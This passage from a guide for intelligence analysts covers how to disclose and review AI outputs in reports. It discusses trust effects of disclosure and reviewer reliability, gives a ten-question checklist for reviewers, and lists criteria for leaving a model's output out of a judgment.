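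Disclosure can also harm the person who makes it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. An analyst therefore has a reason not to mention the AI, so an agency should not leave the decision entirely to her.

A good description should make readers trust a well-tested output more than an untested one, but none of these experiments measured that. An agency could measure it cheaply by giving two groups of officials the same report with different descriptors, one showing strong test results and one showing none, and asking both groups how likely the plant is to make weapons. If both groups gave the same answer, the descriptor would not be working.

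### A checklist for the reviewer

Reviewers can disagree as much as readers. In the experiment in which 15 people scored reports on criteria from Directive 203, the reliability of a single person's score was 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three people's scores and 0.90 for the average of all 15. The scorers were graduate students and recent graduates, and the intelligence problems were invented, so professional reviewers might do better or worse. Some scorers complained that the criteria gave more credit for including a feature, such as a separate heading for evidence, than for its quality. They also felt that an analyst who explained a probability badly could lose more marks than one who never explained it.

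When a judgment depends on an AI output, three reviewers should therefore answer the following questions separately before comparing answers. They should write down the words in the report that support each answer, so that they don't answer "yes" on the basis of a heading alone.

1. Does the report cite the original photograph, call or document wherever a person could confirm the point from it?
2. Could someone find this exact output, and the version that produced it, from the endnote?
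3. Does the descriptor give counts from a test on similar cases, or state that there was no such test?
4. Does it name the untested conditions that apply here, and who is withholding what?
5. Would a reader know whose number each percentage is, and what it measures?
6. Are the verbs right? A model can flag, translate or summarize, but "assess" and "confirm" are for people.
7. Does the report state whether independent evidence supports the output, and mention any evidence against it?
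8. If someone copied only the main judgment, would its dependence on the output still be clear?
9. Do the opening summary, maps, briefing notes and less classified versions keep the same caveat?
10. If a model summarized other reports, did a person compare the summary with them? *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers useful questions for this, including whether the summary drops words such as "may" and "suggests," presents a hypothesis as a fact, or turns one source's claim into a general consensus.

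The analyst should leave the output out of the report if:

- the judgment would be equally strong without it;
- it only repeats a source that the report already cites;
- nobody can establish which system or version produced it;
- the agency has withdrawn that version for a fault that could affect this case;
- it is a conclusion about intentions that the analyst could not defend herself.

Lack of testing is not on this list. If an untested flag is the only sign of a serious danger, leaving it out could also mislead the reader. The analyst can report the flag as a lead, without judging that the plant makes weapons, and ask for the photograph or inspection that would settle the question.
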